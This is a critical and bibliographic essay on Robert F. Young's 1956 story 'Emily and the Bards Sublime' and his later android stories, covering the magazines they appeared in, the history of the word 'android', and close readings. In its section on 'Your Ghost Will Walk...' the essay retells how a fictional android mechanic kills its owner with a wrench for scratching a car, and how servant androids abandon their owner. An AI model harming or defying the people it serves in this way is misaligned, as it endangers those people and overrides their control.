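# Robert F. Young's "Emily and the Bards Sublime" and its android poets

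## Robert F. Young and the publication of the story

"Emily and the Bards Sublime" is a science fiction short story by the American writer Robert F. Young, published in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in July 1956. Emily looks after android copies of great poets in a museum that wants the space for old cars. The androids do little except recite verse when prompted, but she loves them anyway. The reason to read the story is the question of whether she is making a mistake. Young returned to androids of this kind in 1957 and 1960.

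### Young's working life

Young (1915–1986) was a native of Silver Creek, New York, on Lake Erie, and died there. Edgar Rice Burroughs's Tarzan books and H. G. Wells's *Men Like Gods* brought him to science fiction, according to *Stories (by date)*, Fantasy & Science Fiction's index of what it has printed. He served in the Pacific in the Second World War and was working in a steel mill when he sold his first story. Malcolm Edwards and John Clute write in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Young, Robert F* that he held several menial jobs before writing full time.

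That last part is hard to reconcile with Young's job as a janitor in the Buffalo public schools, which science fiction readers learned about only near the end of his life. The columnist behind Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps* wondered whether Young did all his writing while he held that job. He bought a reprint of Young's first collection, hoping the introduction by the writer Avram Davidson would help, but it didn't. Much about Young's life remains obscure.

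Young's first published story, "The Black Deep Thou Wingest", appeared in *Startling Stories* in June 1953. Its title comes from Shelley's "To a Skylark", with "blue" changed to "black". Young kept borrowing from poets for his titles. Three years later, he took "bards sublime" from Longfellow's "The Day Is Done" for his story about a museum's android poets. The title of its 1957 companion story, "Your Ghost Will Walk...", comes from Robert Browning.

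He continued writing for more than three decades, almost entirely short fiction. Sources differ on how many stories he wrote. The *Reading the Pulps* column gives over 150, Ramble House's *Robert F. Young*, which introduces a posthumous selection, gives about 180, and the notes in the magazine's index give more than 200. He sold to *Playboy* and *The Saturday Evening Post* as well as to most of the American science fiction magazines. His five novels came late, the first in 1975 and only in French, and most are expansions of magazine stories. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Robert F. Young* records a 1965 Hugo nomination for "Little Dog Gone", but he never won the award, which science fiction fans vote on.

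Young was a magazine writer, and most of his work left the newsstand when the next issue arrived. Apart from its magazine publication, "Emily" has appeared in only one book.

### The magazine and its editor

*The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, or *F&SF*, began in the autumn of 1949 under the editors Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas. According to Mike Ashley's entry *Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, The* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, they dropped interior illustrations and the standards of the pulps, the cheap adventure magazines in which American science fiction had grown up. They asked for prose as good as that in the glossy general magazines, and they mixed new work with reprints of writers such as Oscar Wilde, Robert Graves and P. G. Wodehouse.

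In the 1950s readers counted *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* (*F&SF*) as one of a "Big Three" with *Astounding* and *Galaxy*. In a division that Ashley admits is simplistic, *Astounding* published science-heavy stories, *Galaxy* published social satire, and *F&SF* published literary stories and unusual ones. Young's story could have gone to *Galaxy* as a satire on museum budgets, but *F&SF* was a more natural home because the story is also meant for readers who enjoy Tennyson.

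Boucher was running the magazine alone by then, as he did from September 1954 to August 1958. His real name was William Anthony Parker White (1911–1968), and he was a detective novelist and a reviewer for the *New York Times*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Boucher, Anthony*, he was also the first person to translate Jorge Luis Borges into English, and he occasionally published his own verse in *F&SF* under the pen name Herman W. Mudgett. He accepted work that other editors would not. Walter M. Miller could not sell the story that opens *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, about monks who guard what remains of a lost civilisation's learning, until Boucher printed it in April 1955. The second part ran in August 1956, one month after "Emily".

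Young may have written "Emily" with this editor in mind, but we need not assume so. The story was his first in *F&SF*. "Flying Pan" followed in November, and Edwards and Clute think that his best work generally appeared there from then on.

### What "android" meant to readers in 1956

The androids in Young's story are machines that look human. Each is built to order for an owner and speaks from internal recordings, which Young calls tapes. A regular reader of science fiction in 1956 would probably have expected something different, because "android" then usually meant a synthetic human of flesh and blood.

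His sense of "android" is the older one. Brian Stableford and John Clute, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Androids*, find "androides" in English in 1727, in a reference to the artificial man that the medieval alchemist Albertus Magnus supposedly tried to make. The word was then used for automata, mechanical figures that imitate living things. "Robot" first referred to biological beings. Karel Čapek took it from a Czech word for forced labour for his play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots grow in vats. The two words swapped meanings during the 1930s, as World Wide Words, a site on the history of English vocabulary, points out. Edmond Hamilton's Captain Future adventures made the new distinction familiar in the 1940s by giving the hero a metal robot and a biological android as sidekicks.

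Stories about biological androids had a political side. In Clifford Simak's *Time and Again*, a *Galaxy* serial of 1950, androids are slaves who want their freedom. The strongest support for their cause is the discovery that androids, like all living creatures, carry a kind of alien companion that stands in for the soul. William Tenn's "Down Among the Dead Men" (1954) is another plea on androids' behalf. *F&SF* had printed its own android story in August 1954, Alfred Bester's murder mystery "Fondly Fahrenheit", which depends on confusion between the real person and the artificial one. Stableford and Clute observe that science fiction writers have almost always sided with androids against their owners.

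Simak sides with androids because of their likeness to humans. The android turns out to have whatever makes it wrong to own a human being, so it is wrong to own the android too. That argument hardly applies to Young's machines. The publisher's synopsis in BingeBooks' *Bruggil's Bride* describes the heroine of that 1960 story much as one would describe an appliance. She comes off a production line with batteries under a ten-year guarantee and the voice of the soprano Kirsten Flagstad on her tapes. The museum's poets are tape machines too, and if Emily owes them anything, it is probably not because they have hidden souls. The reason might be the verse they carry, or what letting them be scrapped would do to her.

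Young's usage was not an error, since the convention was loose and writers sometimes called a manlike machine an android long after Captain Future. But the convention meant that his first readers came to "Emily" ready to sympathize with a different sort of creature.

### Where the story appeared

"Emily and the Bards Sublime" is on pages 71 to 81 of the July 1956 issue, which sold for 35 cents. It appears between "White Goddess" by Idris Seabright (a pen name of Margaret St. Clair) and R. V. Cassill's "The Waiting Room". FantLab's *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, July 1956* lists Isaac Asimov's "The Dying Night" first and Arthur C. Clarke's "No Morning After" last. Lord Dunsany's "The Club Secretary", just before Clarke's story, is about a man out walking who strays into the grounds of a club that admits only the best poets. A reader's blog post, *The Magazine of Fantasy and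 Science Fiction, July 1956* (2020), retells both Dunsany's story and Young's, each of which has great poets gathered in a building.

Young included "Emily" in his first collection, *The Worlds of Robert F. Young* (1965). The editions below come from Author Wars' bibliographic record of the story, *Emily and the Bards Sublime*.

| Publication | Publisher | Price | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F&SF*, July 1956 | Fantasy House | $0.35 | digest magazine |
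| *The Worlds of Robert F. Young*, 1965 | Simon & Schuster | $4.50 | hardcover, 224 pages |
| the same, British edition | Gollancz | 18 shillings | hardcover, 224 pages |
| the same, British book club edition | The Science Fiction Book Club | none listed | hardcover, 224 pages |
| the same, British paperback | Panther | 5 shillings | paperback, 187 pages |
| the same, 2017 reprint | White Ivy Press | $14.99 | trade paperback, 226 pages |

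The Gollancz and Panther editions were priced in shillings, so they date from before February 1971, when Britain changed to decimal currency. One online contents list for the book club edition, *The Worlds of Robert F Young*, dates the book to 1956. That can't be right, since the same list includes "A Drink of Darkness", a story from 1962.

The collection holds sixteen stories. Worlds Without End's entry for *The Worlds of Robert F. Young* gives two of them, "Emily" and "Your Ghost Will Walk...", the series label "Poetic Androids", and the Author Wars record gives "Emily" the same label. The label is a cataloguer's tag and is not evidence that Young planned a series. The collection does not include "Bruggil's Bride", which features Young's android singer.

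There is little record of the story outside that book. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Robert F Young Chronology*, which tracks appearances in anthologies, lists two of Young's stories from 1956, but not "Emily". Boucher edited an annual volume of the best from *F&SF* and evidently did not choose "Emily", though he included Young's "Goddess in Granite" in the 1958 volume. Locus, the field's trade magazine, compiled an index for 1984 to 1998 that lists "Added Inducement" and "Flying Pan", two other stories from the 1965 collection, but not "Emily".

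The Author Wars record lists no translation either, but the omission is weaker evidence here. *F&SF* had a French sister magazine, *Fiction*, from October 1953, and French and Italian magazines printed a good deal of Young's work. A French or Italian translation of "Emily" could easily exist without being listed in an English-language catalogue.

"Emily" never appeared in *Fantastic Universe*, a lesser magazine of the time. Young did publish two other stories there, "The Other Kids" in March 1956, before "Emily" came out, and "Collector's Item" that September, after it.

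### The car stories

The magazine *If* printed Young's "Chrome Pastures" in April 1956, three months before "Emily". Edwards and Clute group it with two later stories from *F&SF*, "Thirty Days Had September" (October 1957) and "Romance in a Twenty-First Century Used-Car Lot" (November 1960), as satires that take the American mania for cars to absurd lengths. In "Romance", people wear their cars as clothing, and going without one is indecent. "Thirty Days Had September" also has a subject closer to Emily's museum. In it, a family man brings home a second-hand android schoolteacher, a relic from before television took over the classroom.

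These stories did better with anthologists than "Emily" did. "Chrome Pastures" appeared in *The Second World of If* in 1958, and Groff Conklin chose "Thirty Days Had September" for his *12 Great Classics of Science Fiction* in 1963.

Young also liked to combine cars with old books. The title of "The Quest of the Holy Grille" (1964) puns on the Grail and a car's grille, and he later expanded the story into a novel published only in French. Another of his titles is "St. George and the Dragonmotive". Edwards and Clute don't include "Emily" in their list of car satires, but it is similar to them. Cars were already an interest of Young's when he needed something for the public to prefer to poetry.

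Because the museum replaces its android poets with cars, the directors are choosing between two outdated manufactured goods, and they pick the one that draws a crowd. The story would have set machines against people if the poets had made way for paintings or living actors. Young may or may not have intended to avoid that contrast by choosing cars.

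## Emily and the poets in the museum

Emily Meredith is assistant curator of the Hall of Poets in a twenty-first-century museum, and her favourite android is Alfred, Lord Tennyson. Visitors mostly prefer the Hall of the Automobile and the Hall of Electric Appliances. Emily has been waiting for years for the public to see what her poets are worth, according to the blog post *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, July 1956*, which retells the plot up to its crisis.

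The crisis comes when Mr. Brandon, the curator, tells Emily that the directors have agreed to let him dismantle the poets' hall. He wants the space for a new exhibit, the Chrome Age of the Automobile. The museum already has a hall of cars, so the poets are making way for more of what visitors already like. The exhibit's name plays on the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages, and the joke would have been pointed in 1956, when new American cars were covered in chrome. As in his car satires, Young was presenting the cars on his readers' own streets as museum pieces.

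Brandon says that the poets will go into storage, but Emily realises that they will go to the scrap heap, including Tennyson, Shelley, Leigh Hunt and William Cowper. If Brandon knows this too, he says "storage" to soften the news, which he would have no reason to do unless he expected Emily to mind what happens to the androids after they leave the hall.

The blogger doesn't say what Emily does next. He or she calls the resolution gentle and impractical and mentions showmanship as well as poetry, so Young probably didn't end the story with the poets being crushed while Emily looks on. But this description doesn't establish that the poets survive or that Emily keeps her job.

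### How the poets recite

As far as the blogger could tell, the androids do nothing but recite when prompted. When somebody says the right words, the android plays the matching passage from its tapes. It's less clear what it does when somebody says the wrong words, but presumably it can't make up an answer.

In this invented example, Emily is closing the hall for the night and remarks to the android Tennyson that the sun has set. It answers with "Crossing the Bar", which opens with sunset and the evening star. The real Tennyson wrote the poem about his own death in 1889, at the age of eighty, and it ends with his hope of seeing his "Pilot" face to face. Emily would hear an old man talking about dying, but the android would play the same lines for a bored child who made the same remark.

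This makes the recitations poor evidence about what, if anything, goes on inside the androids. The "I" in "Crossing the Bar" is Tennyson, who was thinking about his own death. An actor who recites the poem is also speaking as Tennyson, but you can ask the actor afterwards what he thinks about death himself. If the androids can only recite, they can't answer that question, and an android Tennyson that was terrified of being scrapped would give Emily the same poem as one that felt nothing.

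It also means Emily would largely steer any conversation. After years in the hall, she probably knows which words bring out which poem. If Tennyson's reply suits the moment, that may be because she chose the prompt for it, as someone chooses a record to suit their mood.

### Reciting and composing

Real poets respond to prompts as well. In 1783 Cowper's friend Lady Austen urged him to write something in blank verse, and when he asked for a subject, she suggested the sofa. He wrote *The Task* (1785), which starts with a short history of seats and runs to about 5,000 lines, covering gardening, winter evenings and the slave trade. An android Cowper could have the whole poem on its tapes and begin reciting it whenever a visitor said "sofa", but it couldn't produce a poem on a subject Cowper never wrote about.

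So the androids don't seem to create anything, and the case for keeping them has to rest on what they do for existing poems. Storing the poems isn't enough, because books do that more cheaply, and unless the books of Young's twenty-first century have gone too, no poem disappears when the museum scraps an android. The case can't rest on preserving the poets' voices either. Tennyson recorded some of his verse on wax cylinders in 1890, including "The Charge of the Light Brigade", and the recordings survive. Shelley, Hunt and Cowper died before Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, so whoever built their androids would have had to guess what they sounded like.

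Unlike a book, an android gives people an occasion to hear the poem. A visitor who would never open Tennyson's collected works might say good morning to a bearded man in a museum and hear a poem in reply. That has some value, although it evidently doesn't happen often in this museum.

In Plato's dialogue *Ion*, Socrates questions a man who performs Homer for a living. Ion is brilliant on Homer but falls asleep when people discuss any other poet, and Socrates argues that someone who really understood poetry could talk about all of it. He concludes that Ion works by inspiration. He compares the Muse to a magnet holding up a chain of iron rings, with the poet as the first ring, the reciter as the next and the audience as the last. The android Tennyson is a narrower specialist than Ion, who can talk about Homer as well as recite him. But in Socrates' account, a poem needs a reciter for its force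 to reach the audience. Emily's problem, even before Brandon mentions cars, is that hardly anyone comes to listen to her poets.

### Longfellow's "bards sublime"

Young's title comes from "The Day Is Done", which Henry Wadsworth Longfellow wrote in 1844 to introduce *The Waif*, an anthology he had edited, mostly of verse by lesser-known poets. The speaker watches the lights of a village through rain and mist, feels vaguely sad, and asks a companion to read a poem aloud. He wants one by a humbler poet whose songs "gushed from his heart", not by the "grand old masters" or the "bards sublime", whose footsteps echo "through the corridors of Time". Their "mighty thoughts" remind him of endless effort, and tonight he wants to rest.

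Longfellow's request is modest, and it suited him as an editor with a book of minor verse to sell. He thinks the great poets are wrong for one tired evening, but he isn't saying that they are bad or that people should stop reading them.

Young's title pairs Emily with the poets Longfellow advised against. She still wants the bards sublime, and her favourite, a Poet Laureate and a peer, is about as grand as a poet can be. The visitors follow only half of Longfellow's advice, since they turn away from the great poets but go to look at appliances instead of asking for humbler poets.

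The poets in the hall don't all fit Longfellow's division between grand and humble poets. Leigh Hunt is best known for short, friendly pieces such as "Jenny Kiss'd Me", and much of Cowper's writing is about his garden and his pets. Either would have suited Longfellow's speaker. Even Tennyson has become humble in at least one sense, since few people visit him in the museum any more. If Young disagreed with Longfellow, it was probably over the idea that grand poets can't be comforting, since Emily seems to find comfort in Tennyson.

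The end of Longfellow's poem matters more for the androids. The speaker asks his companion to read "the poem of thy choice" and "lend to the rhyme of the poet / The beauty of thy voice", and promises that the cares of the day will then steal away. The companion hasn't written a word, but the evening depends on her. This is a good defence of reciting, and it would cover the androids if the speaker wanted only a voice. But he also wants the poem to be chosen by someone who knows him and can see what sort of evening it is. An android with a fixed set of prompts can recite a poem, but Emily has to choose it.

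### Why Emily cares

If Emily feels compassion in the ordinary sense, she thinks that something bad is going to happen *to* the poets. There is some support for this, since she looks after them, has a favourite among them, and cares whether they are stored or scrapped. People do mind when someone destroys a thing they love, but "scrap" seems to upset Emily more than that, perhaps because she hears it as news of several deaths.

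In the blogger's account, the poets show no sign of minding Brandon's plan. None of them objects to it or even notices it, and none runs away, as androids do in Young's companion story of the following year. This doesn't prove that they feel nothing, since a creature that could only speak in quotations would have trouble objecting to anything. But Emily has only their human appearance and some very moving words by long-dead men to go on.

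Cowper might have taken her side anyway. In the last book of *The Task* he writes that he wouldn't count among his friends a man who "needlessly sets foot upon a worm", and he doesn't first work out how much a worm can suffer. Part of his complaint is that the man lacks a certain sensitivity, however good his manners are. Someone could say the same of Brandon, who can scrap a thing with Tennyson's face because he needs the floor space. The argument is weaker for androids, because a worm is alive and might well feel the boot. If the androids are only tape players, refusing to scrap them looks less like kindness and more like being fooled by a good likeness.

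The case that Emily cares about the verse is stronger. For years she has wanted the public to appreciate the poets. This makes sense if she loves poems and thinks other people are missing out, but it would be odd if she merely pitied the androids, since a crowd would do nothing for them if they can't enjoy it. Her love of verse would also explain why storage would be bad news even if Brandon were telling the truth, because nobody would hear the poems in a storeroom. It doesn't explain why scrap would be so much worse. If she cared only about verse, she ought to accept an identical new Tennyson with the same tapes, and it's hard to believe she would do so calmly.

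Another possible reading is that Emily is lonely. She spends her days in an unpopular hall with a great man who always answers when she says the right thing. Her name may be a hint. Tennyson's wife was Emily Sellwood, who managed his household and answered his letters for many years, and Young knew his poets well enough to have chosen the name on purpose. But Emily is a common name, and the blogger tells us nothing about her life outside the museum. Her hopes for the public also count against this reading, since a woman who wanted Tennyson for company would have some reason to be glad that the hall was quiet.

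Emily probably loves the verse and has become attached to the particular machines that speak it. People get attached to a violin or an old house without supposing that it has feelings, and they aren't making a mistake when they grieve over it. Emily would be mistaken only if she also believed that the scrap heap would hurt Tennyson. Her response to Brandon's plan is the best test of this. Rescuing only Tennyson would suggest that she needed company, while finding an audience for all the poets would suggest that she had been thinking of the poems all along.

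## Android poets and singers as servants, 1957 and 1960

Anthony Boucher printed Young's second story about android poets, "Your Ghost Will Walk...", in the July 1957 issue of Fantasy & Science Fiction. In his headnote, he called the "problem of poetical androids" a subject worth revisiting and wrote that their tapes hold "a lyric heritage to which a world no longer listens". Emily faced the same problem in the museum. The androids in the new story, copies of Robert Browning and Elizabeth Barrett, recite to each other, so each has at least one listener.

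Boucher also called Young's treatment tender, though an android in the story beats a man to death with a wrench.

### The butler and the maid

A recluse named Mrs. Walhurst ordered the two poets from a manufacturer called Androids, Inc. After her death, an auctioneer stood them on a block outside her crumbling Victorian house, with their long hair and period clothes, and the businessmen in the crowd laughed. Mr. Wade laughed too, but then he realized he could turn them into a butler and a maid for much less than new servants would cost, and nobody bid against him. The poets, Robert and Elizabeth, became Bob and Betty. Young never gives their surname, but he quotes the Brownings' poems and mentions Wimpole Street, where Elizabeth Barrett lived in her father's house until she left to join Robert Browning in 1846.

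Wade kept their old tapes because new ones were expensive, so his servants, Bob and Betty, still have all their poetry. They quote it to each other while they cook the family's dinner outdoors. Bob says "You'll love me yet", and Betty asks him to "say over again, and yet once over again" that he loves her. Sometimes they forget the meat and it burns, and Wade shouts that he will have their tapes cut out. He doesn't mean it, since he would have to pay for replacements, but they can't know that. One evening, after he repeats the threat, they leave the dishes in the sink and walk away.

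Young chose the quotations well. Betty's line opens one of the *Sonnets from the Portuguese*, which Elizabeth Barrett wrote during her courtship. The sonnet asks the lover to repeat himself as often as he likes, provided he remembers "to love me also in silence with thy soul". A tape can repeat the words, but it is unclear whether Bob can also love in silence.

Another of Bob's lines, about never painting pictures or carving statues for her, comes from "One Word More", in which Browning tells his wife that verse is the only art he can offer, which is even truer of Bob.

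### Wade's own poetry

Wade manufactures talking cigarette cases. When the owner presses a button, the case ejects a cigarette and plays a tiny record of a rhyme Wade has written. His newest rhyme begins "Smoke me early, smoke me late, / Smoke me if you're underweight" and later calls the cigarette nutritious. By 1957 Americans had been reading news reports about smoking and lung cancer for several years.

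Wade is the only character in the story who composes anything, while Betty and Bob only play back recorded verse. But his work is not very original. The verse he recites to them about his car, "My heart's on the highways, / My hand's at the wheel", is adapted from Robert Burns's "My Heart's in the Highlands". Burns said that he had taken his own opening from an old song. Wade's poems also reach the public much as the Brownings' poems reach the Wades' lawn, from a recording inside a manufactured object.

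Wade also tells the androids that an artist is indebted to the economic system that gives him his leisure, and should help make that system permanent in return. He calls their own poems "silly words". His one admirer is Charley, the android who looks after his cars and tells him he must be a genius. Wade may well have ordered this admiration, since Young cuts away from the sale just as Wade is about to list the other traits he wants.

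The contest is rigged. mporcius (2024), in *F&SF, July 1957*, complains that Young doesn't try to persuade anyone that television and cars are bad for people, but assumes that his readers already think so and will enjoy seeing a suburban car owner murdered. The complaint is fair as far as the poetry goes. Readers already knew that the Brownings wrote better than a man selling cigarette cases. Wade would have been a harder test if he had written one decent line about someone he loved.

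Still, the comparison shows that borrowed words can suit the person who says them. People who read a Shakespeare sonnet at a wedding aren't insincere just because they didn't write it. Wade's words are his own, but they are suited only to making a sale.

### Charley and the Cadillacs

Charley cost ten times as much as Betty and Bob together. Wade wanted an android that would love cars, Cadillacs especially, because it would service them better and also guard them at night. The salesman from Androids, Inc. was reluctant. He said too much affection made androids unstable, and the company didn't want one attacking a human being, even a thief. Wade thought that would be good publicity. The salesman warned him again that affection is "an unpredictable quality, even in humans", but Wade interrupted, and the company built what he asked for.

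In 1942, Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a built-in rule against harming people. Androids, Inc. evidently builds its androids without such a rule, or lets the customer override it.

Wade gets an early warning when Charley scolds him for driving on fresh tar, which Charley regards as a kind of sacrilege. Wade nearly snaps at him, but remembers that this is the attitude he paid for and apologises. On the night that Betty and Bob leave, he takes Charley along to help catch them. When Wade gets out of the car, the cigarette case sticking out of his pocket leaves a long scratch on the fender. He wails that the runaways made him do it and that he could kill them with his bare hands. Charley comes at him with a twelve-inch wrench. Wade shouts that he is Charley's owner, but this doesn't stop him. Afterwards Charley fetches what Young calls an "auto-first-aid kit" and starts touching up the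 paint.

Charley's behavior is not quite "unpredictable", since he does what Wade wanted done to anyone who harmed the car. Wade never pictured himself as that person. He had specified a love of Cadillacs and assumed that some of it would extend to their owner. The salesman was right to worry, but it would have been more useful to warn Wade that Charley would be entirely consistent.

### The highway

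Wade has to get out of the car because Betty and Bob can't see it. Mrs. Walhurst thought automobiles unsuitable for two Victorian poets and kept cars out of the androids' memory banks. Wade never paid to have them added, since a butler and a maid didn't need to know about them. When he drives up beside the couple and calls to them, they take no notice, and he realises that they can't respond to a man inside something that isn't real to them. They are walking calmly towards highway 999 for the same reason.

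It's hard to imagine how this would work in detail. An android that merely lacked the word "car" would still see a large gold object in the driveway. Young needs a stronger kind of blindness, but he doesn't explain how Betty and Bob could have it and still work for months or years at a house with two Cadillacs, apparently without walking into either. He gives Wade a similar blindness. Moonlight covers the hills as Wade drives after them, but he notices nothing outside the beam of his headlights.

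Alternatively, the androids may hear Wade and not care to answer the man who wants to cut out their tapes. His explanation about memory banks is a guess he makes at that moment. But he knows what he did and didn't pay for, and if he is wrong, they are choosing to walk into the traffic.

Young took his title and last lines from *De Gustibus*, in which Browning imagines a friend's ghost coming across a boy and a girl courting in an English lane. He tells the ghost to step back out of the moonlight and let them pass, "as they will too soon", because youth and spring don't last. In Young's story, Betty and Bob are on the road to highway 999, and the line suggests a more immediate end. The story stops before they reach the traffic, but mporcius takes their deaths as implied, and so would most readers.

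Bob's last words are "The year's at the spring". *Robert Browning's Poetry and Prose* (1945) prints the lyric among its extracts from *Pippa Passes*, Browning's verse drama of 1841. Pippa, a girl from a silk mill, sings it on her one holiday of the year as she walks past a house where a wife and her lover have just murdered the husband. She walks on without knowing about the murder, just as Bob says the line without knowing that Wade is lying dead on the road behind him. I suspect few magazine readers caught the parallel, but Young very likely intended it. In Browning's play the song fills the lover with remorse, whereas Charley goes on painting.

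Earlier that evening, Mrs. Wade tells her husband about another runaway she saw on the news. It was an old model that somebody had bought to save money, a mechanic called "Kelly or Shelley or something", and it died trying to cross highway 656. In *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction, July 1956*, Emily expects the Shelley in her museum to be scrapped with other poets. Perhaps someone bought it instead and made it a mechanic. That's only an inference, because Mrs. Wade isn't sure of the name, and somebody could have ordered a different Shelley, just as a recluse could order a Browning.

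### What the tapes mean to Betty and Bob

While looking for the androids, Wade wonders whether his threat drove them away. He dismisses the idea, reasoning that they are only androids and that their tapes couldn't mean anything to them.

Young writes earlier that Betty and Bob were aware that "without their tapes they would cease to be themselves for each ...". Without his tapes Bob could still carry a tray and answer to his name, but he would no longer be anyone Betty knew. Wade has changed their names, clothes, hair and work, and they are still devoted to each other, so none of those things was essential. Just before he dies, Wade unknowingly comes to share their view. He decides to replace their tapes with recordings of his own verse, and reflects with pleasure that this would completely destroy them and make them more useful.

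Their behaviour fits what Young says about them. They stop reciting when Wade comes near, and after they burn the dinner they hurry to make up for it. When he complains about "silly words", Betty repeats the phrase, which is not from Elizabeth Barrett's poems. They also say "Yes, Mr. Wade" and "Certainly, Mr. Wade", whereas Emily's poets seem to have no plain speech besides their poems.

Some evidence counts against this. Young says that, as androids, they can't tell a person's real motives from his apparent ones. Mrs. Walhurst ordered them as a pair, presumably so that they would court each other, and in that case their exchange of love poems is not surprising. They also go on reciting while a man screams behind them. In their last exchange, Betty asks "How do I love thee" and Bob responds with a remark about the season, as if each were playing a favourite passage without listening to the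 other.

Young settles the matter by stating flatly that Betty and Bob were aware. He invented them, so if he says that they know what they stand to lose, they do. Somebody designed them to love each other, but that doesn't prove otherwise. Young says that the mechanic Charley's feeling for cars was inbuilt but "a true love just the same", and he would hardly say less of Betty and Bob. The remark comes while Wade is admiring his purchase, so it may be partly Wade's opinion.

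Wade couldn't read the narration, however. All he had to go on was two machines that looked like people, some burnt steaks and a lot of quotations, and his conclusion wasn't stupid. Emily had even less evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. Wade's real fault is that he thought of the right explanation for their running away and dropped it at once, even though they would lose everything if he was wrong and leaving their tapes alone would only have spoiled a few of his dinners.

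### Isolde's owners

Young used Androids, Inc. again in "Bruggil's Bride", published in the March 1960 issue of *Fantastic Universe*, which was the magazine's last according to Author Wars' *Fantastic Universe, March 1960*. The story opens in 2241, and the android is Isolde, the heroine of Wagner's opera *Tristan und Isolde*. Her tapes contain the voice of Kirsten Flagstad, a Norwegian who was the leading Wagnerian soprano of her day and was still alive when the story came out.

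Isolde sings one season in New York for the hundred or so people who still like Wagner. Then a crook bribes the storeroom watchman and takes her to a converter, who gives her a maid's dress, teaches her to scrub floors and alters her face to look servile. The converter leaves her voice tapes alone because changing them would be too intricate, so she answers every remark with whichever passage of Wagner it triggers. A trader buys her and takes her into space, where she passes from one owner to another.

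| Owner or audience | How they come by her | What they make of her singing |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderzee, a shopkeeper | Buys her at auction for 1,100 credits, having forgotten to ask if she can talk | A sign that he has made a bad bargain, for which he blames her |
| Customers at a tavern | Vanderzee hires her out there in the evenings | An idiot's ranting, and very funny |
| Parkhurst, a drunk who used to go to the opera | Steals her from Vanderzee's shed | Wagner, and a reason to stay sober |
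| Newell, a missionary | Buys her from Parkhurst | Young doesn't say |
| The Idwandanans, who kill Newell | Find her on his ship | The bride of their god Bruggil, telling them to build her temple faster |
| Swenson, a slave trader | Takes her from the temple | The language of some remote world |

Hardly anyone understands German by 2241, so the words don't help any of them. Only Parkhurst knows what he is hearing. His taste is as good as Emily's, but it doesn't make him treat Isolde well. He wants her for what she can do for him, and when his money runs out he sells her for a tenth of her value and spends the money on drink. He has never heard her sing the Liebestod, the closing scene of the opera and the music he loves best. Three days later he is sober enough to understand what he has done, and he hangs himself.

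The Idwandanans are the worst part of the story. Young based these inhabitants of another planet on colonial adventure fiction about the Pacific. They are cannibals with stiffened scarlet hair who take a pale woman for a goddess because a knife doesn't hurt her. Swenson's slave ship is called the *Malaita*, after an island in the Solomons where recruiters collected plantation labourers in the nineteenth century, often by force or fraud, so Young evidently knew the history. He doesn't approve of Swenson's trade, and he has the chief outwit Swenson twice and free the captives in the hold. But he uses the Idwandanans' deaths for excitement and reserves the pathos for the android and Swenson.

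### The Liebestod

Swenson has never seen an android and thinks that Isolde is a real woman. He could escape more easily alone, but he takes her with him. In the forest he puts his coat over her at night, though she has a thermostat and isn't cold. He loses a forearm getting her onto Newell's old ship, and in his haste he sets a course for the wrong planet. As he weakens, she cooks for him, feeds him and darns his socks, as the converter had equipped her to do. Swenson's kindness depends on his mistaking her for a woman, and it comes a few days after he filled his hold with people he meant to sell.

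Swenson dies as they land on an empty coast beside a grey sea. Isolde's batteries are nearly flat. She goes outside, looks up at the stars and sings the Liebestod, which Wagner's Isolde sings over Tristan's body. Then she goes back in and sinks onto Swenson's chest as the motor in her heart stops.

Young offers several reasons for the song, each introduced with "perhaps": the look on Swenson's face, the way he lay on the couch, his kindness to her, or the sound of the surf. Only the kindness suggests grief. Most of these could be cues, since the last act of the opera takes place at Tristan's castle above the sea, with Tristan dying on a couch. An android that sings whatever its surroundings set off might well begin the Liebestod there without any feeling for Swenson.

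Until the last scene of "Bruggil's Bride", Young avoids saying outright that Isolde has a mind. She watches the temple going up "or seemed to be watching". There he writes about her vast sorrow and the orchestra she hears in her fading brain. She has an inner life by the end, but it may be that of the opera's Isolde. Young refers to the dead Swenson as Tristan from then on, and it isn't clear that she knows he was anyone else.

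Her love could still be real despite this. In Wagner's opera, Tristan and Isolde declare their love after drinking a love potion that Isolde's maid has given them in place of poison, and audiences still weep for them.

Young also has her begin the Liebestod with "So might we die as ne'er to part", a line that actually comes from the love duet in the second act, where Tristan sings it first. The duet's music returns in the closing scene, and Young probably misremembered the words or used a loose translation. If he chose the line deliberately, this is the only time in her life that she departs from the score, and she does so to sing half of a duet.

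## What critics and a later writer made of the idea

Critics have written little about "Emily and the Bards Sublime", and there appears to be no scholarly study of it. Most of the relevant commentary is about Young's work as a whole or the 1965 collection that included the story.

### Reviewers and reference books

Author Wars lists reviews of the collection by the well-known reviewers Judith Merril (*F&SF*, April 1965), Robert Silverberg (*Amazing Stories*, May 1965), and P. Schuyler Miller (*Analog*, February 1966).

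Algis Budrys, a novelist who wrote the book column for Galaxy (1965), was unenthusiastic about the book. He admired "Goddess in Granite", in which a man climbs a mountain that a lost race carved into a sleeping woman, but he called most of the other stories propaganda or piffle. By propaganda he meant stories of the kind *If* had once favoured, which attacked technology as the enemy of the soul. He granted that this school had produced some good work and that Young was among its best writers, but he advised readers to wait for the paperback.

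Budrys doesn't mention "Emily", and it would be an awkward case for him. The story sides with poetry against cars, which sounds like the propaganda he had in mind, but the poets Emily wants to save are also machines. His complaint fits "Your Ghost Will Walk..." better, although its lovers are machines too.

Budrys called Avram Davidson's introduction "really an expanded F&SF blurb". Davidson had written many such blurbs as editor of *F&SF*, a post he held until 1964. Neither Budrys nor the later columnist who bought the book for its introduction mentions anything in it about "Emily".

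Malcolm Edwards and John Clute are slightly kinder in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. They call Young slick, polished, readable and often superficial. They think his best stories have some of the emotional force of Ray Bradbury, Robert Nathan or Theodore Sturgeon, and that his romantic sensibility turns mawkish only "at rare intervals". They expect readers to remember him for some of the acerbic short stories of his early career. "Emily" is an early story, and its Chrome Age of the Automobile is an acerbic joke, but Young doesn't seem to be mocking Emily herself.

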